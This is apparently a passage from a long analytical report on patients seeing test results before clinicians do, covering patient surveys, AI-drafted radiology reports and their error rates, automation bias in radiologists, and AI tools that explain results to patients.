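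A figure from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, seems to contradict all this. The AMA's *Preventing patient harm* reports that 65% of patients want to speak to their physician before they get life-changing results. The AMA surveyed 1,000 patients in early 2022 and first asked whether they would prefer their provider to contact them before results appeared in the portal. Of these, 42.4% said yes, 42.6% said no and 15% were unsure. It then asked those who had said no whether it would make a difference if the results showed a debilitating, life-limiting or terminal illness in them or their family, and 54% said it would. The 65% appears to be the original 42.4% plus 54% of the 42.6% who had said no.

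That sum is a reasonable estimate of how many people have some reservation about reading terrible news alone. It is poor evidence for holding back ordinary results, on which the same respondents were evenly divided. Someone could also answer yes to "Would it make a difference?" but no to "Would you wait?" The association published the figure in a document urging the government to let doctors withhold distressing results, and it gave no response rate.

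A survey of people who have had cancer supports the doctors more directly. For *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses*, researchers at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, wrote in January 2025 to 14,561 patients diagnosed from 2019 to 2023, and 2,412 replied. According to UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026), 75% would prefer to learn of a cancer diagnosis from their physician, in person or by video.

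Only 170 of the respondents had learned of their cancer through the portal, and Cancer Health reports their answers separately. Of these, 59% had been alone at the time. Even so, 54% would choose the portal for a future diagnosis, compared with 20% of those who had first heard from a physician. The experience may have been less bad than people imagine, or people who like portals may be more likely to look before the doctor calls. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

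| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* | Portal users at four academic centres | Do you want results at once, even before your clinician has reviewed them? | 96% yes |
| Suresh and colleagues | Vanderbilt patients who had recently viewed results | How will you view future results? | 88% at once, 6% after speaking to a clinician, 6% unsure |
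| AMA | 1,000 patients across the country | Should your provider contact you before results reach the portal? | 42% yes, 43% no, 15% unsure |
| *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* | People who have had cancer, at one centre | How would you want to learn of a future cancer diagnosis? | 75% from a doctor, 23% from a portal |

UT Southwestern also took part in the four-centre survey, where 95.7% of its patients wanted immediate release. About a quarter of those patients listed cancer among their conditions. Since the 95.7% and the 75% came from the same institution, differences between patients are unlikely to fully explain the gap. The four-centre survey covered test results in general, most of which are undramatic, while the other covered the worst result most people can imagine.

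The same person may also want to hear bad news from a doctor and still refuse to wait for it. One contributor to *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) is a patient with a slow-growing brain tumour. She would prefer to discuss her scans face to face with her oncologist, but when asked whether she would wait 24 hours or longer for that conversation, she answers "Absolutely not." A survey will therefore overstate support for a hold if it offers a doctor's call without mentioning the delay, and understate it if it offers speed without mentioning cancer.

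### The case for each order

Supporters of immediate release point first to the harm of waiting. *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging* covers Vanderbilt in 2022 and 2023, when the hospital released all results immediately. As Ross and colleagues summarise it, patients repeatedly checked the portal while waiting for 26% of results, and for 39% of results from the most sensitive tests. These patients were waiting only for the laboratory or the radiologist, and holding the results would have made them wait longer.

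A hold also leaves patients waiting for a call that may never come. In the survey of four centres, 12.6% of patients who had reviewed results said that nobody had ever contacted them about a result. Many of those results were presumably normal, but a patient who hears nothing cannot tell whether the result was normal or the clinic overlooked it. According to a commentary summarised by OpenNotes, which promotes patients' access to their records, delays may increase the risk of missed follow-up. Immediate release also lets patients choose when to open a result, which a hold does not.

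The best reply from clinicians is that leaving a result unopened is harder than it sounds. The alert arrives at a time the patient did not choose, and the patient has to decide whether to open the result without knowing what it says. If the patient reads bad news on a Friday, a reassuring call on Monday does little about the distress of the weekend. A relative told the AMA about a woman with breast cancer whose pathology report appeared late on a Friday, after her surgeon's office had closed. It showed cancer at the edge of the removed tissue and in three lymph nodes, and she could not reach anyone involved in her care until the following week.

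A doctor who calls before the patient sees the result can give the diagnosis and the plan together. A state bill quoted in AMA's *States move to give patients more control over test results* would give the ordering physician time to answer questions about prognosis and treatment and to gather resources for the patient. Large surveys can easily hide the patients who most need this call, because few of the results they cover bring news of this kind.

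For routine blood tests, the evidence favours immediate release. Few patients become more anxious, most of those who do would look again, and a hold would make everyone wait. The clinicians' case for a hold is much stronger for biopsies and other tests that may reveal cancer, where patients' stated preferences change and anxiety rises more often. But a hold helps only if the clinician talks to the patient before it expires, and Mayo's experience suggests that it often expires before the clinician has opened the report.

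Some of the conversation could take place before the test. Ross and colleagues propose that clinicians, when they order one, tell the patient five things or ask about them:

1. The result may reach the patient before the clinician can call.
2. The patient can look at once or wait.
3. A patient who looks can read about the result on a trusted website.
4. The clinician describes the best and worst cases, and how the clinic would make contact in each.
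5. The clinician asks what questions the patient has.

They also want portals to use different alerts for "you have a new test result" and "you have a message from your team", so that patients can ignore the first and wait for the second. Nobody has yet shown that this works. In the survey of four centres, patients whose clinician had explained the reason for the test had 30% lower odds of greater worry, but the confidence interval ran from 69% lower to 59% higher. Ross and colleagues reply that the survey's yes-or-no question did not distinguish careful conversations from passing remarks. That criticism is fair, but their own proposal remains untested.

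In the national survey, only 28% of patients with recent tests said they had a choice about receiving results before their clinician could discuss them. The share was no higher among people with a recent cancer diagnosis (27%). Richwine and colleagues say that, in their experience, most record systems need custom work before patients can choose when particular results appear.

### The harm that nobody counted

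These studies recorded who opened a result, how many messages followed, how patients felt and what they wanted next time. None measured clinical harm or established whether anyone stopped a medicine, went to an emergency department or skipped an appointment because of what they had read.

A cardiologist told the American Medical Association about a healthy patient who saw "chronic kidney disease, Stage 3" on a form, which the cardiologist considered a mild impairment. The patient, whose brother was on dialysis, died by suicide soon afterwards. His family said he had been distraught at the thought of needing dialysis himself. He left no note, and the cardiologist wondered whether the misreading had contributed. The association describes this and its other stories as anecdotal.

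Surveys are a poor way to find harm this rare. If seeing results first seriously injured one patient in 10,000, a survey of 8,139 people would on average include fewer than one of them, and patients who died could not respond. Hospital records would be more useful. Mayo and Vanderbilt know when each hold ended and which patients opened which results, so their researchers could compare emergency visits, self-harm and time to treatment before and after the holds ended. The comparison could also reveal benefits, such as patients following up on abnormal results that a clinic had overlooked. Until someone does this work, neither side can say that its preferred order is safer.

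### Patients as reviewers

Patients also report mistakes in what they read. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three health systems that let them read their doctors' notes. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting misspellings. Of those, 42.3% (about 9% of all the readers) considered the mistake somewhat or very serious.

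Some of these patients caught errors that their clinicians had missed. One noticed that a pathology summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes while the full report listed three, a difference that changed the treatment options. The physician had read only the summary. Another patient's clinician had counselled her to end her pregnancy because the note recorded a 25 mm sac with no sign of an embryo. The patient compared the note with her ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm.

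The 21.1% does not measure the share of mistakes that patients caught, because the researchers did not check the patients' claims against the facts and nobody knows how many mistakes the patients overlooked. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* cautions that patients and clinicians may disagree about what counts as an error. A quarter of patients with a master's degree or doctorate reported a mistake, compared with 12% of those who had not gone beyond high school. This gap probably reflects differences in how patients review notes, since doctors are unlikely to write worse notes about better-educated patients.

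When patients find a mistake, somebody still has to correct it, and many patients don't report what they find. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* describes a study in which 17% of 8,648 patients and parents found an error, but only 56% of the parents who found one told their child's provider. In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42% of patients who noticed an error or omission did nothing about it. A clinic that relies on patients to catch mistakes therefore needs an easy way for them to report mistakes and someone to act on the reports.

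This argument supports giving patients access more strongly than it supports giving it immediately. If results are held for two or three days, patients can still check them, but later. The delay matters if a clinician might act on the error in the meantime, as with the pregnancy, and much less if treatment is weeks away. Hiding results until a doctor calls is riskier, because if the doctor overlooks a result, the patient has no chance to notice it either.

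*Closing the loop in radiology* (Tsushima and Taketomi-Takahashi, 2026) proposes patients' access to scan reports as an additional layer of safety. Patients know which knee hurts and whether a surgeon has removed their gallbladder, so they could catch mistakes about either, but few could look at a scan and find a tumour that the report fails to mention. The same limits would apply if software had written the report. None of these studies separated AI-written text from human writing, or asked patients whether they would still want a report at once if no radiologist had checked it.

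## Radiology reports drafted by AI

Radiologists usually look at the images and dictate a report, often by correcting a template that describes a normal scan. AI software can now draft the report from the images. The radiologist edits and signs the draft, and in most US hospitals signing it releases it to the patient portal, as with any other report. Patients often open reports before the ordering clinician does, so the radiologist may be the only person who checks the report before the patient reads it.

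### From the image to the signature

The fullest account of AI drafting in daily use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in and around Chicago that built its own model. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe these steps:

1. A technologist takes the X-ray, and the hospital's computers send it to the model with the reason for the examination and the latest earlier X-ray of the same body part.
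2. The model writes a draft, typically in three seconds.
3. The draft waits in the radiologist's usual reporting software as a template that the radiologist can choose or ignore.
4. The radiologist interprets the images and edits the draft.
5. The radiologist signs, and the final report enters the patient's record.

Treating doctors can read a trainee's preliminary report, but only approved senior radiologists could open the AI drafts. This prevented anyone from acting on an unsigned draft, which may become a record the patient can demand once someone acts on it. It also meant that the drafts did not help an emergency doctor waiting at night for a radiologist.

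At the fourth step, the review gate, radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently and amended the draft as needed, according to Huang and colleagues. The hospital could log which drafts radiologists used, how long they took and how many words they changed, but not whether they looked at every part of the image. An ethics board waived the requirement for patients' consent to the study because it considered the risk minimal, so many patients presumably never learned that software had drafted their report.

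### What the drafting trials measured

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the drafts. The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Radiologists in a control group, who never used the drafts, did not speed up.

The time saved varied widely between radiologists. Of the 22 who used the drafts, 15 became faster and seven became slower. The busiest saved less than three seconds per X-ray, while the second busiest went from 143.5 seconds to 84.8. Multiplying each radiologist's average saving by the number of X-rays they read suggests that the second busiest accounts for about four fifths of all the time saved. The researchers' statistical model still showed a saving when they removed any single radiologist. Timing started when the radiologist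 opened the images, so it included looking as well as writing. The times therefore cannot show whether the second busiest radiologist only stopped dictating sentences that the draft already contained or also began to look less carefully.

Radiologists generally edited the drafts, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft in a typical chest report and about 63 in a typical report on other body parts. Some of those edits must have been stylistic, and a quarter of chest reports had 16 or fewer changes per 100 words.

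Other radiologists reread 800 of the X-rays, half from each period, and graded the signed reports from 1 to 4 without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. This is the best evidence so far on errors that remain in signed reports, because the graders judged the final text against the images. But with only 400 reports in each group, a doubling of serious errors from 1% to 2% would have added about four cases, which could easily be chance. The graders also agreed unanimously on the accuracy score for only 61.4% of the X-rays. Since the researchers did not trace the remaining errors back to the drafts, the study does not show what share of the AI's errors radiologists caught before signing.

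Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. There were 17 addenda with AI drafts (about 0.14% of reports) and 16 without (about 0.13%). A radiologist can write an addendum only after somebody notices the mistake, and by then the patient may have read the original report.

*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Chinese trial that randomly assigned six junior radiologists at three hospitals to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model for chest X-rays. One junior from each group reported on each of 297 patients. Those with drafts took an average of 119.4 seconds per report rather than 146.6, and experienced radiologists rated their reports 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for the other group. A senior radiologist revised and signed the reports before patients could see them.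 The ratings apply to what the juniors wrote, so the trial measured the errors that reached the senior radiologist but not how many reached patients.

One worrying result of this trial is that juniors with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of cases, compared with 36.4% for those without, although both groups read X-rays of the same patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave juniors the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. The trial did not check the diagnoses against CT scans or the later course of the illness, so it is unclear whether the drafts helped juniors find pneumonia or led them to see it where there was none. With only three radiologists in each group, personal habits could also explain some of the gap.

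Bai and colleagues hope that clearer drafts will let senior radiologists review faster too. Faster review would be welcome if the seniors had fewer mistakes to fix. But if they sped up only because the text read well, their second check would be weaker, and the first check would already depend on software.

An older and much smaller experiment came closer to measuring what reviewers catch, because the researchers planted the errors. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans, with one to three mistakes in half of the drafts. Three readers, two of them still in training, edited either a draft or a normal template. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. Another radiologist then checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant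 errors with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Acosta and colleagues could have used this design to report a catch rate, the share of planted errors that the readers removed. They reported the total number of significant errors instead, and only 30 of the signed reports had started as drafts. Their pilot is mainly useful as a model for a larger trial with real AI drafts.

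Newer studies report bigger time savings, but most include little information about errors that remain in the finished reports. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tested a model that drafts reports on chest and abdominal CT scans. With it, six junior and mid-level radiologists wrote chest reports 29.6% faster and abdominal reports that were 11.3% more complete. Two senior radiologists scored the reports for accuracy without knowing which were written with AI. This is a sound way to compare overall quality, but an average score can hide a few dangerous mistakes.

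In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers reported that AI cut the time they spent on each CT scan from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. The researchers also asked them whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. Readers are poorly placed to judge this, because anyone who noticed they had been misled would presumably have corrected the report.

The error rate of the drafts themselves is better documented. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed from 2.4 million examinations. Nine radiologists judged unedited AI reports and the original human reports on 561 chest X-rays, with three judges for each. They found critical errors, those that could affect the patient's care, in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the human ones. They would have left 79.3% of the AI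 reports and 84.6% of the human ones unchanged.

If a radiologist signed MAIRA-X's drafts unread, the share of reports with critical errors would rise from 3.0% to 4.6%. Just to get back to 3.0%, the radiologist would have to correct at least 35% of the drafts with critical errors (1.6 divided by 4.6) and introduce no new ones, which seems achievable. Addenda are a poor measure of how often critical errors occur. The 3.0% rate is more than 20 times the share of Northwestern reports that received an addendum, although the two hospital groups differ and half of the MAIRA-X sample consisted of harder cases with tubes or catheters in the chest.

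Other comparisons also found AI drafts close to human reports. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They saw omissions in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the human ones. These reviewers were evidently stricter than the nine who judged MAIRA-X, so comparing AI with humans within each study is safer than comparing error rates across studies.

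| Study | Time without and with AI | What the graders scored | Did it measure errors that survive signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 189.2 and 159.8 seconds | Signed reports | Yes, but without tracing them to the draft |
| Bai and colleagues | 146.6 and 119.4 seconds | Juniors' reports before a senior revised them | No |
| Acosta and colleagues | 573 and 435 seconds (medians) | Signed reports in a simulation | Yes, in 59 reports |
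| Wang and colleagues | 29.6% faster for chest CT | Reports by junior and mid-level radiologists | Only through overall accuracy scores |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26.25 and 13.13 minutes, by readers' own account | The AI's output and its effect on the reader | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nobody edited the drafts | Unedited drafts and original reports | Only for the human reports |

AI is now used in far more reports than these trials covered. Mosaic Clinical Technologies states in *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) that radiologists at affiliated practices write 75% of their daily reports with its software, which they first used on patients in spring 2025. The company calls the software AI-assisted, but it may not draft findings from the image. Still, at 100,000 reports a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of serious errors would affect 100 patients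 daily, and a study of 800 reports would be too small to detect it.

### An alert that went to nobody

Northwestern also tested whether the drafts could bring urgent cases to a radiologist sooner. Software searched each draft for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can kill if untreated. It ignored patients in whom doctors would expect the condition, such as those who had just had chest surgery. Between 5 February and 24 April 2024, the software screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78.

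No doctor or patient received these alerts. The software ran in shadow mode, writing each flag to a database, typically 24 seconds after the X-ray was complete. Meanwhile, radiologists worked through their queues as usual and typically notified the treating team after 24.5 minutes. In live use, a flag would be meant to get a radiologist to look at the X-ray sooner. The radiologist would receive it before signing the report, and the patient would still see only the signed report.

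The researchers later identified 33 X-rays in which a radiologist had found an unexpected pneumothorax and alerted the treating team. The software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 56% to 85%. The radiologist had described eight of the nine pneumothoraces it missed as small, suspected or uncertain. The count leaves out any case that both the radiologist and the software overlooked.

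Pneumothorax appears on so few X-rays that even with a specificity of 99.9%, a sizable share of flags can be wrong. Of the 78 flags, 22 were for X-rays on which the radiologist reported no pneumothorax. But there was only about one flag a day across the whole hospital system, so checking them all would take very little work.

The alert would help mostly by shortening rare long delays. One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, once a senior radiologist had read the X-ray. Another patient's treating team learned of the condition 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level suddenly dropped. This kind of alert uses AI to decide which case a human reviews first, so a false alarm takes up about a minute of a radiologist's time, whereas a mistake in a drafted report can reach the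 patient if a radiologist signs it.

### Whether the radiologist looks first

The share of errors a radiologist catches in an AI draft can depend on whether they read the draft first and then check it against the image, or form a view of the image first and then compare it with the draft. Both methods count as review before release and end in the same signature.

The best-known warning about showing radiologists the AI's output first comes from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.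 The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These numbers compare good suggestions with bad ones, so part of the gap exists because the good suggestions helped. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. A more accurate tool would mislead readers in fewer cases, but it would also give them less reason to be suspicious. The experiment is strong evidence that experts can follow a wrong suggestion, but we can infer little from it about how often they do so at work.

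An obvious remedy is to make radiologists record their own view before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. The radiologists either saw the AI's findings at once or entered provisional answers first. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

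Recording a view first therefore protects radiologists from bad advice but makes them ignore some good advice. How much this matters depends on how often the software detects what the radiologist misses. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, reports that in internal tests across 14 important kinds of finding, the company's drafting tool included an average of 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. If independent tests confirm this, a radiologist who dismisses the draft too readily will leave disease unreported.

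Radiologists can overrule correct AI findings even when they see them first. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers reported on the same chest X-rays three times, the last time with a form that AI had filled in. The AI alone scored better than the readers who used it, so the readers must have overruled some correct entries. The researchers suggest that the timing of the AI's output could matter, but they tested only one timing.

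Two newer studies asked people for an opinion before and after they saw AI output. In one, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which studied people who take or interpret X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). Bad advice still reduced accuracy even though participants had already committed to an answer. The drop appears far smaller than the one among Dratsch's readers, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

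*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiologists in training gave for changing their ratings of mammograms. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, and about as many trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital can see such changes if it records the radiologist's opinion both before and after they see the AI's output, but a system that starts with an AI draft stores only that draft and the signed report.

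Time pressure probably makes it riskier for radiologists to see the AI's draft first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathologists, found that AI recommendations pulled the experts' estimates towards them, and that the experts relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. Drafting tools promise to save time, and Huang and colleagues described the saving at Northwestern as about 67 radiologist shifts instead of 79. If a hospital filled the saved time with more X-rays, it would put its radiologists back under the kind of time pressure that made the pathologists rely more on the AI.

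The remedy is harder to apply to report drafting than to mammogram ratings. A draft saves time because the radiologist does not have to write the report, so a radiologist who wrote a complete report first would save no time. A workable compromise might be for the radiologist to enter "normal" or "abnormal", and the most important finding, before the draft opens. The drafting trials compared drafts with no drafts, so they cannot show how much time a draft would still save with this extra step.

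Such a step should help most with omissions. Sharma and colleagues found that 12.7% of MAIRA-X's reports omitted at least one finding or device, compared with 8.0% of human reports. Mistakes within sentences were almost equally common in both (12.3% and 11.0%). A radiologist reading the draft can dispute a wrong sentence, but will notice a missing finding only after searching the image.

Some designs make omissions even harder to spot. Acosta's software highlighted the abnormal findings in each draft, both correct and incorrect, which drew readers' attention to what the draft already contained. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product that collects findings from the AI models a practice has chosen and inserts them into the radiologist's templates. If a template lists the bones as normal by default,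 and none of the chosen models checks for fractures, the draft will list the bones as normal even though no person or program has examined them.

### Normal X-rays reported without a radiologist

In Europe, software can already issue some reports without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which examines chest X-rays, finalises a report when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The company says a hospital first tries the software on old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports on new ones, and only then lets it report alone.

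In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested the ChestLink software on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided which were truly normal. The software would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) on its own. That is 7.8% of all the X-rays, a modest reduction in the radiologists' workload. The software classified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as abnormal (99.1%), while the hospitals' radiologists had done so for only 72.3% in their original reports. Radiologists may leave minor abnormalities out of a report on purpose, so the fairer comparison is on X-rays with critical findings, of which the software classified 99.8% as abnormal and the radiologists 93.5%.

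The software would therefore have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and ten were abnormal. About one in 13 of its unreviewed "normal" reports would have been wrong, though most of the missed findings were not critical. This rate looks high because 72% of the patients in the sample had abnormal X-rays. In a clinic where only 10% do, the same software would clear about 253 of every 1,000 X-rays, and on average fewer than one of those would be abnormal. Radiologists who reviewed all 253 would find almost no errors, so holding reports for human review is much harder to justify there than in a hospital where most X-rays are abnormal.

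The Danish test was retrospective, and none of the software's reports went to a patient. In live use, doctors would be slow to discover errors of this kind, because a normal report gives them no reason to order another scan. A missed tumour might be found only when the patient became ill. To learn much about the software's mistakes, hospitals that let it report alone would have to keep sending radiologists a sample of the X-rays it labelled normal.

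### What the FDA has allowed

US regulators have been more cautious, even about drafts that a radiologist will sign. As of June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had designated two products that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita CXR and Aidoc's First Read, as "breakthrough devices" but had not authorised either for sale. First Read is meant to produce preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in its review, but does not establish that the product is safe or effective.

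Neither product appears to have gained authorisation since. Harrison.ai received a breakthrough designation for its own drafting tool in late November 2026, but says the tool is for investigational use only. The company adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. The FDA has moved faster on software that marks suspected abnormalities on images. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the agency cleared one such product for chest X-rays in September 2026. A radiologist who uses it still has to write up each finding, which takes at least some thought.

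The list of authorised products does not show how many patients already receive reports that began as AI drafts. Northwestern's radiologists were using an in-house model in 2023, long before any of these designations. A patient cannot tell from the signature whether software drafted the report.

The FDA is also paying for better ways to test such reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract under which several language models will grade human and AI reports on about a million examinations. Studies with human readers usually cover a few hundred cases and can easily miss rare errors, so the larger scale is valuable. However, the contractor, Cognita, has its own drafting product awaiting authorisation.

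The method can also miss errors that the radiologist and the AI share, and more examinations will not fix this. It builds on an earlier tool that looks for differences between AI text and a radiologist's report, and it sends the largest disagreements to human experts. If the radiologist and the AI both overlooked the same fracture, their reports would agree, and the jury would find no disagreement to send for expert review.

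## AI explanations of test results

A patient may not understand a radiologist's signed report even when it is accurate. Clinicians often add a plain-language comment, which AI can now write. Some tools draft an explanation for a clinician to approve before the patient sees it. Others answer the patient's questions immediately, without a clinician. In both cases, the result normally appears on the patient portal as soon as it is final, so only the explanation can be held for review.

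### Explanations that a clinician approves

Stanford Health Care in California built a tool on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. When a blood test, scan or biopsy result comes back, the tool drafts a message explaining it. The physician can edit and send the draft, or ignore it. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) reports that ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month, and 24 then used a revised version for two more months.

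Stanford next invited primary care clinicians across its network to use it. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that 244 clinicians used the tool at least once between January and March 2025, and that 93 of them answered a survey. Of those 93, 85% found it easy to use, 72% thought it improved their explanations and 58% used it frequently, but only 54% considered it ready for broad use. They estimated that it saved a median of 1.1 minutes per result, with answers ranging from five minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. Clinicians who gave up after one attempt were probably less likely to reply, so these results may be too favourable.

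Accuracy was the most common complaint, with 13 of the 38 negative remarks in the free-text answers. One clinician wrote that the drafts left out some laboratory values and explained others incorrectly. These clinicians evidently caught some errors, but Shah and colleagues did not check the drafts or the final messages, so their survey cannot show how many errors reached patients.

Epic sells a similar tool, Art, which drafts a comment while the clinician is looking at the result. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, announced that its staff had written more than 55,000 messages with Art's help, and that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from Art's draft. However, clinicians chose when to use the drafts. If they mostly used them for simple results, those patients would have had fewer questions anyway.

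Memorial Hermann reports a time saving of nine seconds per comment, or roughly 137 hours over all 55,000 messages. Stanford clinicians estimated a much larger saving, 1.1 minutes, but that was only their impression. A small saving could be a good sign, because a clinician who checks every sentence of a draft against the record will not finish much sooner than one who writes a short comment without AI.

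### Answers that nobody checks first

Epic also offers patients an assistant, Emmie, which it launched in August 2025 to help them navigate MyChart. In 2026 it added Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's own chart. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* quotes an Epic director who says access to the chart makes the answers noticeably safer and more accurate, but he gives no error rate. The patient's care team cannot see the conversations.

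Oracle Health's portal assistant also answers instantly. Oracle (2025) promised that the assistant would mark AI-written text with a visual bar, cite its sources and make no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The last promise is hard to keep when a patient asks about a test result. In one of Oracle's examples, a patient asks about "eGFR: 52", a measure of kidney function, and the assistant explains what it represents and why doctors monitor it. An eGFR of 52 that persists for three months meets the usual definition of stage 3 chronic kidney disease, the phrase that distressed the patient in the cardiologist's story. An assistant that explains the measure but avoids the diagnosis may leave the patient to look it up elsewhere.

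Patients who look elsewhere for an explanation of their results increasingly use a chatbot with no connection to the hospital. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health all appeared in early 2026. OpenAI estimated at the time that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked a health question each week.

KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes a patient who received explanations of her blood results from both her doctor and an AI. Judith Miller, 76, got an alert on the day of her test that the results were online. Her doctor wrote the next day that they were fine overall. Miller asked about two flagged values, high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap (a measure of the balance of salts in the blood), and put the results into Claude while she waited for a reply. Its answer contained nothing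 alarming, and she stayed calm. Four weeks later, after a couple of reminders, the doctor repeated the blood work and added a test Miller had suggested, and all the results were normal.

Miller heard from her doctor before she asked the chatbot, but the doctor had not covered what worried her. Many other patients will have asked an AI before any clinician has written to them, so the first explanation they read can be unreviewed even if their hospital reviews every explanation it sends. At Vanderbilt, patients opened about seven in ten common laboratory results before their clinicians did. A tool like Art would usually not have produced a comment by then, because it drafts one only when the clinician opens the result.

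A doctor's later comment may not correct a chatbot's mistake. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient at 3 p.m. that a nodule is harmless, and at 6 p.m. her doctor approves a comment recommending another scan in three months. The doctor does not know what the chatbot said, so the comment will not explain why the chatbot was wrong, and the patient may conclude that the second scan is optional. Epic has a fair reason for keeping the conversations private, because some patients use chatbots to ask about symptoms that embarrass them. A button could let patients send a single answer to their doctor and keep the rest private.

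When hospitals hold explanations of test results for review, some patients will ask a chatbot while they wait, and it will have none of their medical history beyond what they type in. Hospitals should count this among the drawbacks of delay. A portal assistant with access to the chart might well give better explanations, even unreviewed, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

### What the explanations do for readers

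Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco ran the largest of the recent tests. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes how they had a secure version of ChatGPT simplify three lung cancer screening reports, one negative, one mixed and one highly suspicious. In July 2025, 1,815 online volunteers read each original report and then the simplified version. The volunteers reported better understanding and less anxiety with the simplified versions, and were more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor that day. People with lower English and health literacy benefited most, according to the Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports*.

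All the volunteers read the original first, so some of the improvement could have come from reading about the same scan twice. They rated their own understanding, and none of them was waiting for their own lung scan results. Less anxiety is not always better, since a person with a highly suspicious scan perhaps ought to be worried enough to call the doctor.

A radiologist had checked the three simplified reports for accuracy before anyone else read them. The study therefore supports explanations that someone has reviewed, but it provides no evidence about what happens when a patient reads a report the AI got wrong.

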